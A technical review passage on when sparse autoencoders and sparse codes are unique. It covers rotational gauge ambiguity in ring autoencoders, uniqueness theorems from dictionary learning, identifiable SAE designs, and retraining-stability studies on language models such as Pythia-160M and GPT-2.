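In the ring model, the input is already a point on a circle. A rotating picture also depends on a single angle, but that angle affects hundreds of pixels in a complicated way. To test whether the ambiguity remains for such images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth took one handwritten Japanese character, 28 by 28 pixels, and made 180 rotated copies covering the full circle. They chose a character without much symmetry because a zero, for example, looks nearly the same after half a turn.

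They trained 1,000 autoencoders on these pictures, each from a different random start. The networks had 32 ReLU units with biases, and training used a weak L1 penalty, weight decay and a little noise in the weights. In a typical network, each active unit responded to a limited range of angles, and the ranges together covered the circle. The number of active units varied from run to run.

The main analysis used the runs that ended with 15 active units, spaced about 24° apart. For each run, the experimenters estimated the gauge angle from the positions of the units' responses and measured the similarity between the codes of two pictures 25° apart. This similarity had a correlation of 0.76 with the absolute value of the gauge angle, while the reconstruction loss had a correlation of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Runs with other numbers of active units showed the same pattern.

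The effect also appeared when they compared whole similarity matrices. Pairs of networks whose gauge angles were further apart had lower CKA scores, with a correlation of −0.91. They also manually shifted the responses of all the units in a trained network around the circle. Each time the shift grew by the distance between neighbouring units, the similarities rose and fell once, as the ring model predicts.

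This is strong evidence that the ring model describes more than hand-placed units. The responses in these networks were irregular and differed in height, yet the angle accounted for more than half of the variation in similarity between runs. However, the experiment used only one character, with exactly equal numbers of pictures at every angle.

The evidence from large image models is weaker. The same study passed 360 rotated copies of the character through three pretrained networks, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, and found that their similarity matrices changed with the starting angle of the series. These models did not learn from evenly rotated images, and their tasks probably depend on which way up an object is. The changes may therefore matter to how the models function, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present them only to show that such dependence on the starting angle can occur.

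### Drift during continued training

A free gauge angle can also drift within a single network during training. After the network has learned to reconstruct its inputs, each small batch still changes the weights in a slightly random direction. Further training corrects changes that make reconstruction worse, but it does not correct rotations of the whole ring, so these accumulate.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth observed this in networks with four units, which they continued to train on one input at a time. The units stayed about 90° apart, but their common angle and the entries of the similarity matrix kept changing. Networks that started from different random weights also ended training with different matrices.

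Inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions can be rotated in d(d − 1)/2 independent ways. When the units come in opposite pairs, the similarity matrix of the 2d inputs along the axes has the same number of independent entries. With three-dimensional inputs and six units, the entries that are not fixed at zero or tied to the diagonal fell into three groups, as predicted, and the entries within each group drifted together. With ten dimensions and 20 units, there were 45 groups.

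Earlier models of drift gave a different result. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) studied networks including a linear autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer. The autoencoder's code also wandered during continued training, but by rotating, so the similarities between inputs stayed the same. In the ring model, the similarities change while the output does not. A changing similarity matrix is therefore not always a sign that a network is treating its inputs differently, as it would be if all drift were rotation.

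This matters for neuroscience because recordings from the cortex sometimes show similarity matrices that change over time while an animal's performance remains stable. A symmetry in the stimuli is one possible explanation, but the simulations do not establish that it explains any particular recording.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that when the similarity between two inputs depends only on the angle between them, rewarding codes whose similarities match those of the inputs does not stop the drift. Turning the ring changes which pairs of inputs the code represents too similarly and which it represents too differently, but the average mismatch over all pairs stays the same. Other researchers have proposed a correction for comparing networks that subtracts the part of the code's similarity matrix that the input similarities explain. This does not remove the dependence on φ either, because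 the subtracted part is the same at every φ.

### More units, or a task with a direction

The gauge angle has less effect on the similarity matrix when many units respond to each input. If every unit still responds to half of the circle and n is a multiple of four, the similarity between perpendicular inputs, divided by the diagonal entry, varies over a range of

(2/n) · tan(π/n)

The variation is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8, and 0.025 for 16. For a large number of units n, it is close to 2π/n², so doubling the number of units cuts it to about a quarter.

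The formula holds only if the width of the units' responses stays fixed as their number grows. If 16 units each respond to an eighth of the circle instead of half, about as many units respond to any one input as in the four-unit ring. The variation is then about as large as with four units, for inputs that are correspondingly closer together. This ambiguity therefore affects sparse codes more than dense ones. An L1 penalty that silences units or narrows the range of each removes the overlap that would otherwise average out the effect of φ. For variables with more dimensions than a circle, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect the number of units needed to suppress the variation to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

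The gauge angle is also irrelevant only for some purposes. One is predicting a label that is the same for every rotated version of an input, such as the name of a character. The statistical relationship between the code and such a label is the same at every gauge angle, so a decoder can recover the label equally well from any of the codes, provided that it adapts to the one it receives.

A task that treats some directions differently can fix the angle. Suppose the four-unit network must also use a weighted sum of its units to report the horizontal part of the input when it is positive, and zero otherwise. At φ = 0, the first unit's activation equals the required output. That output changes slope abruptly at 90° and 270°, and a weighted sum can do so only where some unit switches on or off. Units switch at those angles only if φ is a multiple of 90°, so every solution is the φ = 0 ring with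 its units renamed.

### Building the symmetry into the autoencoder

If a symmetry is known in advance, one can build it into the autoencoder rather than rely on a penalty to fix an angle. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) does this for SAEs trained on the activations of image models. An ordinary SAE may need separate units for the same object in each orientation. The equivariant SAE gives all orientations of an image the same code and represents the rotation separately.

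The method has two parts, which they trained independently. Let a(x) be the image model's activation vector for an image x in a chosen reference orientation, and let gᵖx be the same image after p quarter-turns. In one version, the SAE receives a(gᵖx) but must output a(x), which pushes it to discard the orientation. A matrix M then learns the effect of one quarter-turn on the activations by minimising

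‖a(gᵖx) − Mᵖa(x)‖²

Multiplying the SAE's output by M once for each quarter-turn reconstructs the activations for a rotated image. A second matrix can represent flips in the same way.

This assumes that rotating an image changes the activations roughly linearly. On artificial images of simple shapes, the learned matrices explained at least 97% of the variance in the transformed activations of three models. For one of these, a convolutional autoencoder, assuming that rotation has no effect explained only 18%. For a model trained on blood cell images, the matrices explained 88% to 89%, while assuming no effect explained 78% to 81%.

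Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' codes or reconstructions. The classifiers were most accurate with the symmetric design on the shapes, on 10,000 images of galaxies and on about 42,000 images of blood cells, even when the ordinary SAEs had four times as many units. The symmetric design often had a higher reconstruction error, especially on the galaxies and cells. The type of a galaxy or cell does not depend on its orientation, so these two tests suit a code that ignores orientation.

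*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) had earlier built a known symmetry into dictionary learning in a different way. A group crosscoder takes the activations for an untransformed image and reconstructs the activations for all its transformed versions, so each unit has a separate block of decoder weights for every transformation. These blocks show how a feature changes as the image turns, and they differ between units for curves and units for lines. But the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations, while Erdogan and Lucic's method needs one matrix for all the quarter-turns.

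Erdogan and Lucic's design removes the gauge angle from the code because no unit has a preferred orientation among the four. The experimenter still makes an arbitrary choice of reference orientation, but it is the same for every network. The method covers rotations by multiples of any fixed fraction of a circle, with or without flips. They tested it on artificial data with up to 32 transformations, but their image experiments used only quarter-turns and flips. They leave continuous rotations, such as those of the ring, to future work. Their tests measured classifier accuracy and the recovery of known features, not whether separate runs learned the same units.

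The approach also requires knowing the symmetry beforehand, which is reasonable for images of galaxies and cells but harder for a language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that, in language models, one reason SAEs differ between runs may be that curved concepts, such as the cycle of weekdays, can be divided up in different but equivalent ways.

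## When a sparse code is provably unique

Data that are spread evenly around a circle have many equally good sparse codes. For some other data, mathematicians have proved that only one sparse code is possible. Some of their theorems assume that the dictionary is known and address whether each input has a unique code. Others cover the harder case of an autoencoder, where the dictionary is also unknown. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its activations are non-zero.

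### When atoms cancel

Suppose three atoms of length one lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, with coordinates (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The first atom equals the second minus the third, so adding any number t to the first and third activations and subtracting t from the second leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For the input (2, 1.73), three values of t each give a different code with only two non-zero activations.

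| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 2 | 5 |

All three codes reconstruct the input exactly, and any other input that doesn't lie along one of the atoms also has three such codes. A ReLU rules out only the code with a negative entry. The L1 penalty selects (1, 2, 0), which is wrong if the input was made from three parts of the first atom and two of the third.

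Two different k-sparse codes can reconstruct the same input only if some group of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero although the weights are not all zero. This is because the difference between the codes decodes to zero and has at most 2k non-zero entries. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if a code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero activations reconstructs an input exactly, no other code that sparse does. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad review this and related results in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (2009).

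The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so one-atom codes are unique but two-atom codes need not be. The four atoms in the opening section's example, where two different pairs had the same sum, have a spark of 4, which is one too low to guarantee that two-atom codes are unique.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it can mean checking an enormous number of groups. Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product μ between two different atoms of length one. A code with fewer than

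½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero activations is the unique sparsest code, and it also has the lowest L1 norm of all exact codes. For the three atoms in the plane, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, the same as the limit from the spark.

In larger dictionaries, coherence gives a much weaker guarantee than spark does. A small SAE might have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. If the atoms point in random directions, any 768 of them are linearly independent, so the spark is 769 and codes with up to 384 active units are unique. But the coherence of a dictionary this size is at least about 0.0325, so coherence cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active units.

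### Atoms that nearly cancel

The spark only detects exact cancellation, while real autoencoders leave some reconstruction error, so atoms that nearly cancel are a problem too. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a measure that covers both cases. The restricted isometry constant δₘ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₘ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₘ)‖z‖²

for every m-sparse code z. When δₘ is small, decoding roughly preserves the length of every such code, so groups of m atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular.

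If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the difference between two k-sparse codes cannot decode to zero, so each input has at most one exact k-sparse code. The constant also limits the disagreement when reconstruction is imperfect. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an input to within ε, the distance between them is at most

2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

This guarantees that the code is unique, but finding it could require a search through all combinations of atoms. Candes and Tao proved that under a condition roughly three times as strict, the code also has the lowest L1 norm of all exact codes, so a computer can find it efficiently. For random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, their proof that the condition holds covers only codes with fewer than about 0.023% of the atoms active. In their numerical tests, minimising L1 recovered codes with up to about 17% of the atoms active. L1 may therefore recover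 some codes even when the dictionary fails the condition.

### When the data determine the dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown too, "unique" means unique up to the order and signs of the atoms, whose length is held fixed.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every input is an exact combination of at most k atoms and that the true dictionary never decodes two different k-sparse codes to the same input. In the simplest case, k = 1, every input is a multiple of one atom, and one input per atom is enough to determine the atoms' directions. Inputs that point in different directions can't share an atom, so any other dictionary that gives each input a one-atom code must contain the same directions.

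When k = 2, inputs that use the same pair of atoms lie in a plane. If two pairs share one atom, their planes meet in a line along that atom's direction. The data must therefore contain many combinations of atoms, with enough inputs from each to determine its plane. Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 randomly drawn inputs for every possible combination of k atoms are enough, with probability one. For ten atoms used two at a time, that is 3 × 45 = 135 inputs. For 4,096 atoms used 40 at a time, it is about 10⁹⁸. Hillar and Sommer note that much less data seems to be enough in experiments.

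The theorem covers any method that finds exact k-sparse codes, with or without an L1 penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It also holds when there are more atoms than dimensions, as in an SAE.

A correct atom may still be hard to interpret. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed patches of natural images to half as many dimensions before sparse coding. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating each unit's activations with the uncompressed patches recovered the oriented stripes that sparse coding normally finds in photographs.

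### Far fewer inputs

The required number of inputs falls sharply if there are only as many atoms as dimensions and each source is active independently of the others. If each source is active on 10% of inputs, a unit that mixes two of them is active on 19%, because it is active whenever either source is. The true sources are therefore active on fewer inputs than any other signal that one can extract from the data.

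*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) used this idea to prove that a constant times n log n inputs are enough for n atoms in n dimensions. With high probability, any other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly has a unit that is active more often than any true source. When about one source is active per input, this number is close to the minimum, because with fewer inputs some atoms would probably never appear.

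That theorem concerns exact counts of non-zero activations. Spielman and his co-authors also designed an algorithm that replaces the count with an L1 norm and solves a series of linear programs. They proved that it recovers the dictionary if at most about √n sources are active per input and there are at least about n² log² n inputs.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009) had earlier studied an objective closer to that of an L1 autoencoder in *Dictionary Identification*. They minimised the total L1 norm of all the codes, subject to exact reconstruction and atoms of length one. In their model, each activation is non-zero with probability p, and the non-zero values are Gaussian. With a constant times n log n inputs, the true dictionary is typically a local minimum, provided that its atoms do not overlap too much. They measured each atom's overlap as the square root of the sum of its squared dot products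 with the other atoms. With many inputs, the largest overlap must be below about 1 − p.

This result requires some activations to be exactly zero. Gribonval and Schnass point out that activations from a Laplace distribution almost never are, so the minimum may be close to the true dictionary but will not match it exactly, however many inputs there are.

A local minimum also may not be the best solution. In the earlier example of two independent sources that are each 1, −1 or 0, the mixed code had a lower average L1 norm than the aligned code once each source was active more than about 59% of the time. At 70%, the aligned code is still a local minimum. Rotating it first raises the average norm from 1.40 to 1.46 at about 17°, then lowers it to 1.29 at 45°, where the code is mixed. Training that started near the true dictionary would stay there, while training that started elsewhere could reach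 the mixed code. By contrast, for two perpendicular atoms whose sources are Gaussian when active, rotating by 45° always raises the average norm.

The four guarantees compare as follows.

| Criterion | Number of atoms | Inputs that suffice | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact k-sparsity | Can exceed the dimensions | k + 1 per combination of k atoms | Unique dictionary and codes |
| Exact count of activations | Equal to the dimensions | About n log n | No other dictionary is as sparse |
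| L1, by linear programs | Equal to the dimensions | About n² log² n | The algorithm finds the dictionary |
| L1, over all dictionaries | Equal to the dimensions | About n log n | The true dictionary is a local minimum |

Neither L1 guarantee covers a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, and all four assume data without noise.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

An SAE's codes come from a trained encoder, and Nelson and colleagues proved that the dictionary may not determine them, even if it is identical in every run. Their proof constructs a dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms span the same plane. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two units can be active. The input (1, 1) then has two exact codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). One encoder could always use the first two atoms and another could always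 use the last two, and both would reconstruct every input equally well.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. It also concerns a limit on the number of active units, whereas an L1 penalty would distinguish between the two codes for (1, 1), since their L1 norms are 2 and 1.49.

Nelson and colleagues also proved a positive result. Checking the restricted isometry condition for every combination of atoms is impossible in practice, so they require it only for combinations that occur. Their approximate restricted isometry property takes the units that are active on either of two inputs and requires decoding to roughly preserve the length of any code that uses only those units. The theorem compares two SAEs that both have this property, with a constant δ below 1, and both reconstruct every input to within ε. It makes two main assumptions about the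 codes:

- For every unit, there are two observed sets of active units that have only that unit in common.
- For each observed set of active units, the activations vary in every direction instead of lying on a thinner surface.

If ε is small enough, reordering the units of one SAE and flipping some signs brings both its atoms and its codes close to those of the other. The remaining differences shrink in proportion to ε. The proof resembles the argument about intersecting planes. Each set of active units spans a flat patch, low error forces the patches of the two SAEs to nearly coincide, and the intersections of patches identify single atoms.

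The paper's original assumption about varied activations was too weak. Nelson and colleagues discovered this after the paper was accepted, when they used GPT-6 Astra to help write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof needs inputs that share a set of active units in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed this in only one. They fixed the proof with a stronger assumption, and the conclusion did not change. The Lean version covers the main argument but not the step that derives the shared inputs from the new assumption.

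The theorem requires far lower errors than SAEs achieve. With 40 active units and inputs of length one, the constants in the proof require every error to be below about 0.7% of the input's length, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The lowest mean squared error that Nelson and colleagues report for a language model is 0.148, or a typical error of about 38%. The theorem therefore suggests what might make codes more stable, but it doesn't guarantee stability for any SAE they trained on a language model.

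### Three obstacles and three changes

Nelson and colleagues identify three properties of ordinary SAEs that keep the theory from applying, and they change the TopK design to address each one.

**Non-negative codes.** ReLU and TopK units normally have non-negative activations, so an SAE often learns both an atom and its opposite. A dictionary containing such a pair has a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, so the classical theorems cannot guarantee that any nonzero code is unique. AbsTopK keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so one atom can represent both directions.

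In an ill-conditioned dictionary, atoms that are active together may nearly cancel. An added penalty measures how far from perpendicular the atoms are for the 2k units with the largest pre-activations on an input. It equals the average of (λᵢ − 1)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those atoms. For two unit-length atoms with a dot product of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the penalty is 0.36. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) combines this penalty with AbsTopK.

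A single-layer encoder often can't find the best sparse code, as the earlier example of overlapping atoms showed. The full model, iSAE-ME, therefore repeats the encoding step five times, using a learned matrix to feed each code into the next step.

The penalty lowered the measure from 0.183 to 0.114 on the language model Pythia-160M, close to the value of about 0.10 expected for 80 atoms in random directions. But the measure is an average and the theorem depends on the worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the codes are unique. For 80 atoms, a value of 0.114 means that the eigenvalues' squared deviations from 1 add up to about 9. An eigenvalue of zero, which would mean that some combination of atoms cancels exactly, contributes only 1 to that total.

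### Better agreement on artificial data

To test the changes, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Each had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active units per input. They used artificial data generated from 4,096 known atoms in independent random directions, and real activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M.

The study compared the dictionaries of two SAEs by pairing up their atoms and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 if the dictionaries match perfectly. It compared the codes by dividing the number of units active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one.

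| Data | Design | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
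| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full model learned almost the same dictionary and codes every time. Part of the improvement over TopK comes from how Nelson and colleagues built the data. The true activations could be positive or negative, so a non-negative SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent them but had only 4,096.

The improvement from the repeated encoding steps is more informative. With AbsTopK, the dictionaries agreed well, but the encoders chose quite different units. When Nelson and colleagues kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that picks atoms one at a time, the overlap in chosen units rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the simple encoder had caused most of the disagreement. In a harder test, where the true atoms formed clusters, dictionary agreement was 0.932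 for the full model and 0.633 for TopK.

On Pythia, AbsTopK alone gave the most stable results. Its overlap of 0.631 means two SAEs shared about 31 of their 40 active units on a typical input, compared with about 23 for TopK. The repeated encoding steps gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement in both the dictionary and the codes. The same thing happened on the image model DINOv2, where dictionary agreement was 0.836 for TopK and 0.807 for the full model.

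Matching pursuit also had the opposite effect on Pythia, where it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398 with the AbsTopK dictionaries. The simple encoders thus agreed with each other more than expected from the dictionaries alone, perhaps because their simplicity limited the codes they could produce. The conditioning penalty raised the overlap for matching pursuit to 0.472, as the theory suggests, but lowered it for the SAEs' own encoders.

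Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining obstacle, although they add that the SAEs may be too small for the data. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't have a unique sparse code at this level of sparsity. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the true atoms.

Greater stability also didn't make the SAEs clearly more useful. All four designs detected known concepts in Pythia with about 91% accuracy. On a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, TopK scored 0.381, AbsTopK 0.330 and the full model 0.293.

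### A theory for one feature at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, study when an SAE recovers a model's true features, which is a stronger requirement than agreement between runs. They assume that the model has compressed n non-negative features into fewer than n dimensions. Their SAE uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, has no biases, and minimises reconstruction error without an L1 penalty.

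The main assumption is extreme sparsity, meaning that each feature is zero with a probability that approaches 1, so almost every non-zero input contains only one feature. Cui and colleagues argue that an SAE can then recover n features if it has at least n units, and that the solution is unique if it has exactly n. For ReLU units, they also assume that no two features have a positive dot product. This severely restricts the number of features, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions. Their own artificial test exceeded this limit, using 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the maximum is 40.

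They describe extreme sparsity as necessary as well as sufficient, but their example doesn't support this. It has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an input that contains the first two. They calculate that the encoder misses the second feature, but the input (1, 1) has dot products of 1, 1 and −1 with the three directions, so the ReLU gives the correct code (1, 1, 0). An input with the second and third features would have been a valid example, since their directions cancel. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also shows that data with several active features per input can still have a unique sparse code. Extreme sparsity can therefore be necessary only for particular encoders or sets of features.

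The uniqueness theorem, as stated in June 2025, is also false, and the four-unit ring is a counterexample. Let four features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with one active at a time. Their pairwise dot products are all 0 or −1, as the theorem requires. A ring of four ReLU units, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder and no biases, reconstructs these inputs perfectly at every gauge angle, but it recovers the features only when its units point at them. Cui and colleagues state that an L1 penalty isn't necessary for recovering the features, but here it would select the ring that recovers them when the four features are equally common and equally strong.

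## What retraining shows about sparse autoencoders on language models

The theorems on unique sparse codes rest on assumptions that nobody can check for a real language model. Retraining is a more direct test. Researchers train the same SAE from different random starting weights, usually by changing a number called the seed, and check which units reappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists instability across seeds as a known failure mode of SAEs.

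### Matching units between two runs

Two training runs can learn the same units in different orders, so comparing them requires matching their units first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to match each unit in one SAE with a single unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

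Units in the two SAEs were paired twice, once by comparing their atoms and once by comparing their encoder weights. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their units. In a larger test, on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 units, the figure was 30%.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of units with no counterpart in another run. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the units in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that eventually reaches zero.

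In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among tens of thousands of random atoms would reach less than 0.2. Matches above the 0.7 threshold are therefore not due to chance, but the matched atoms can still be far from identical, with angles of up to about 46 degrees between them.

Other studies report the average cosine of the pairs, which can be high even when many pairs fall below the threshold. For example, if four pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half of the pairs pass. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argue that consistent SAEs are achievable with suitable design choices. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because many units can be lost even when the average is 0.80.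 In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half of the concepts survive retraining and half are new, but the average would be the same if every atom had moved by 60 degrees.

Units without a counterpart in the other run often look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of what activates each unit, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted which new texts would activate the unit. One unit responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. Its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A high-scoring explanation therefore doesn't indicate that another run would find the same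 unit.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Estimating how often a unit reappears after retraining takes more than two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and 64 active per token. For each unit in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that unit's. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

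The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few units were near that average. About half were stable, about a tenth were unstable, and relatively few fell in the middle of the range. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because the matching rule is looser. It compares only the atoms and lets several units share a counterpart.

Unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable units. They also tended to respond to spelling. One, for example, responded to words that begin with "Tor". The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the explanations of unstable units and 11% of those of stable units, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively.

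To measure how much the unstable units matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen units to zero and reconstructed the activations. They removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones to make up for the difference in activity. Removing unstable units barely reduced the explained variance, while removing stable ones reduced it much more. The results were similar when they fed the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured its next-word predictions.

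This is good evidence that unstable units contribute little on average. But both measures average over ordinary text, so a unit important for a few rare inputs would also score low.

More training reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. After 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount, about 8% of the units were still unstable, and the share had almost stopped falling. The share also varies widely between models. In SAEs of the same size, it was 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B and 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 units.

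### Is L1 more stable?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty shared more units between runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference at layer 7 of GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 units each. HierarchicalTopK, one of the designs they tested, trains a single SAE to work at several values of k.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable units | Stable units |
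|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

With just over 60 active units, L1 has almost no unstable units, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. TopK shows the same trade-off, since a larger k improves reconstruction but makes more units unstable.

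The trade-off doesn't account for the whole difference, though. The L1 SAE needs almost three times as many active units as the TopK SAE (91 versus 32) to explain nearly the same share of the variance, but it has about a ninth as many unstable units.

An L1 penalty could plausibly produce this stability because it can favor one code over another that is equally accurate, while TopK does not distinguish between them. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE and made its most important units far more repeatable. Their experiment supports this explanation because it changed only the penalty.

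Some of L1's measured stability may come from duplicate units. The L1 penalty stays the same when an SAE splits one unit into two identical copies that share its activation, and a rule that allows several units to have the same counterpart would count both copies as stable. Duplicates can't explain all of L1's advantage, because Paulo and Belrose also found one using one-to-one pairs. A more basic problem is that separate runs can reach the same wrong answer. For two independent uniform sources, L1 selects the same mixed code every time, so a retraining test would give that code a perfect score.

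*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion as the GPT-2 comparison but is harder to interpret. It compares SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, each against an SAE trained with 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared unit.

| Training tokens | ReLU with L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
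| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token result at the smaller budgets, so two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well with mostly different units. But the two designs differed greatly in sparsity. An L1 SAE with 16,384 units had an L0 of about 1,300 at the weakest penalty, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160. The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. If they did share them, the reported percentages are probably higher than independent runs would give.

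### A subspace that comes back

A missing unit can mean either that the new run ignored a region of activation space or that it described the same region with different atoms. The second case is easy to construct. Suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets consist of perpendicular atoms of length one and span three-dimensional space. But the cosine between any atom in one set and any atom in the other is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7.

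Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs is of this kind. They measured the effective rank of the atoms, which estimates how many directions a set of atoms spreads over. For sets of equal size, it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable atoms and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run described the unstable atoms in other runs almost as well as those in the original run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run also worked nearly as well in another.

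These results show that unstable atoms do not point in arbitrary directions. They are weaker evidence that different runs learn different axes for the same small spaces, because 60% of 768 dimensions is about 460, which is not small. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the squared length of any set of atoms, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed.

A test with known features shows that the mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. They summed eight features to make each input and trained TopK SAEs on these inputs with several seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25, although the atoms learned for them covered a similar subspace in each run.

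The theory of unique codes predicts that codes may not be unique here, because any three of the features in the plane are linearly dependent, so different pairs of them can produce the same sum. An average input contains 1.6 of these features. But a free choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the reappearance rate of 0.25, because four evenly spaced atoms come within 45 degrees of every direction in a plane, which is close enough to pass the threshold. The learned atoms must either leave parts of the plane uncovered or point partly out of it.

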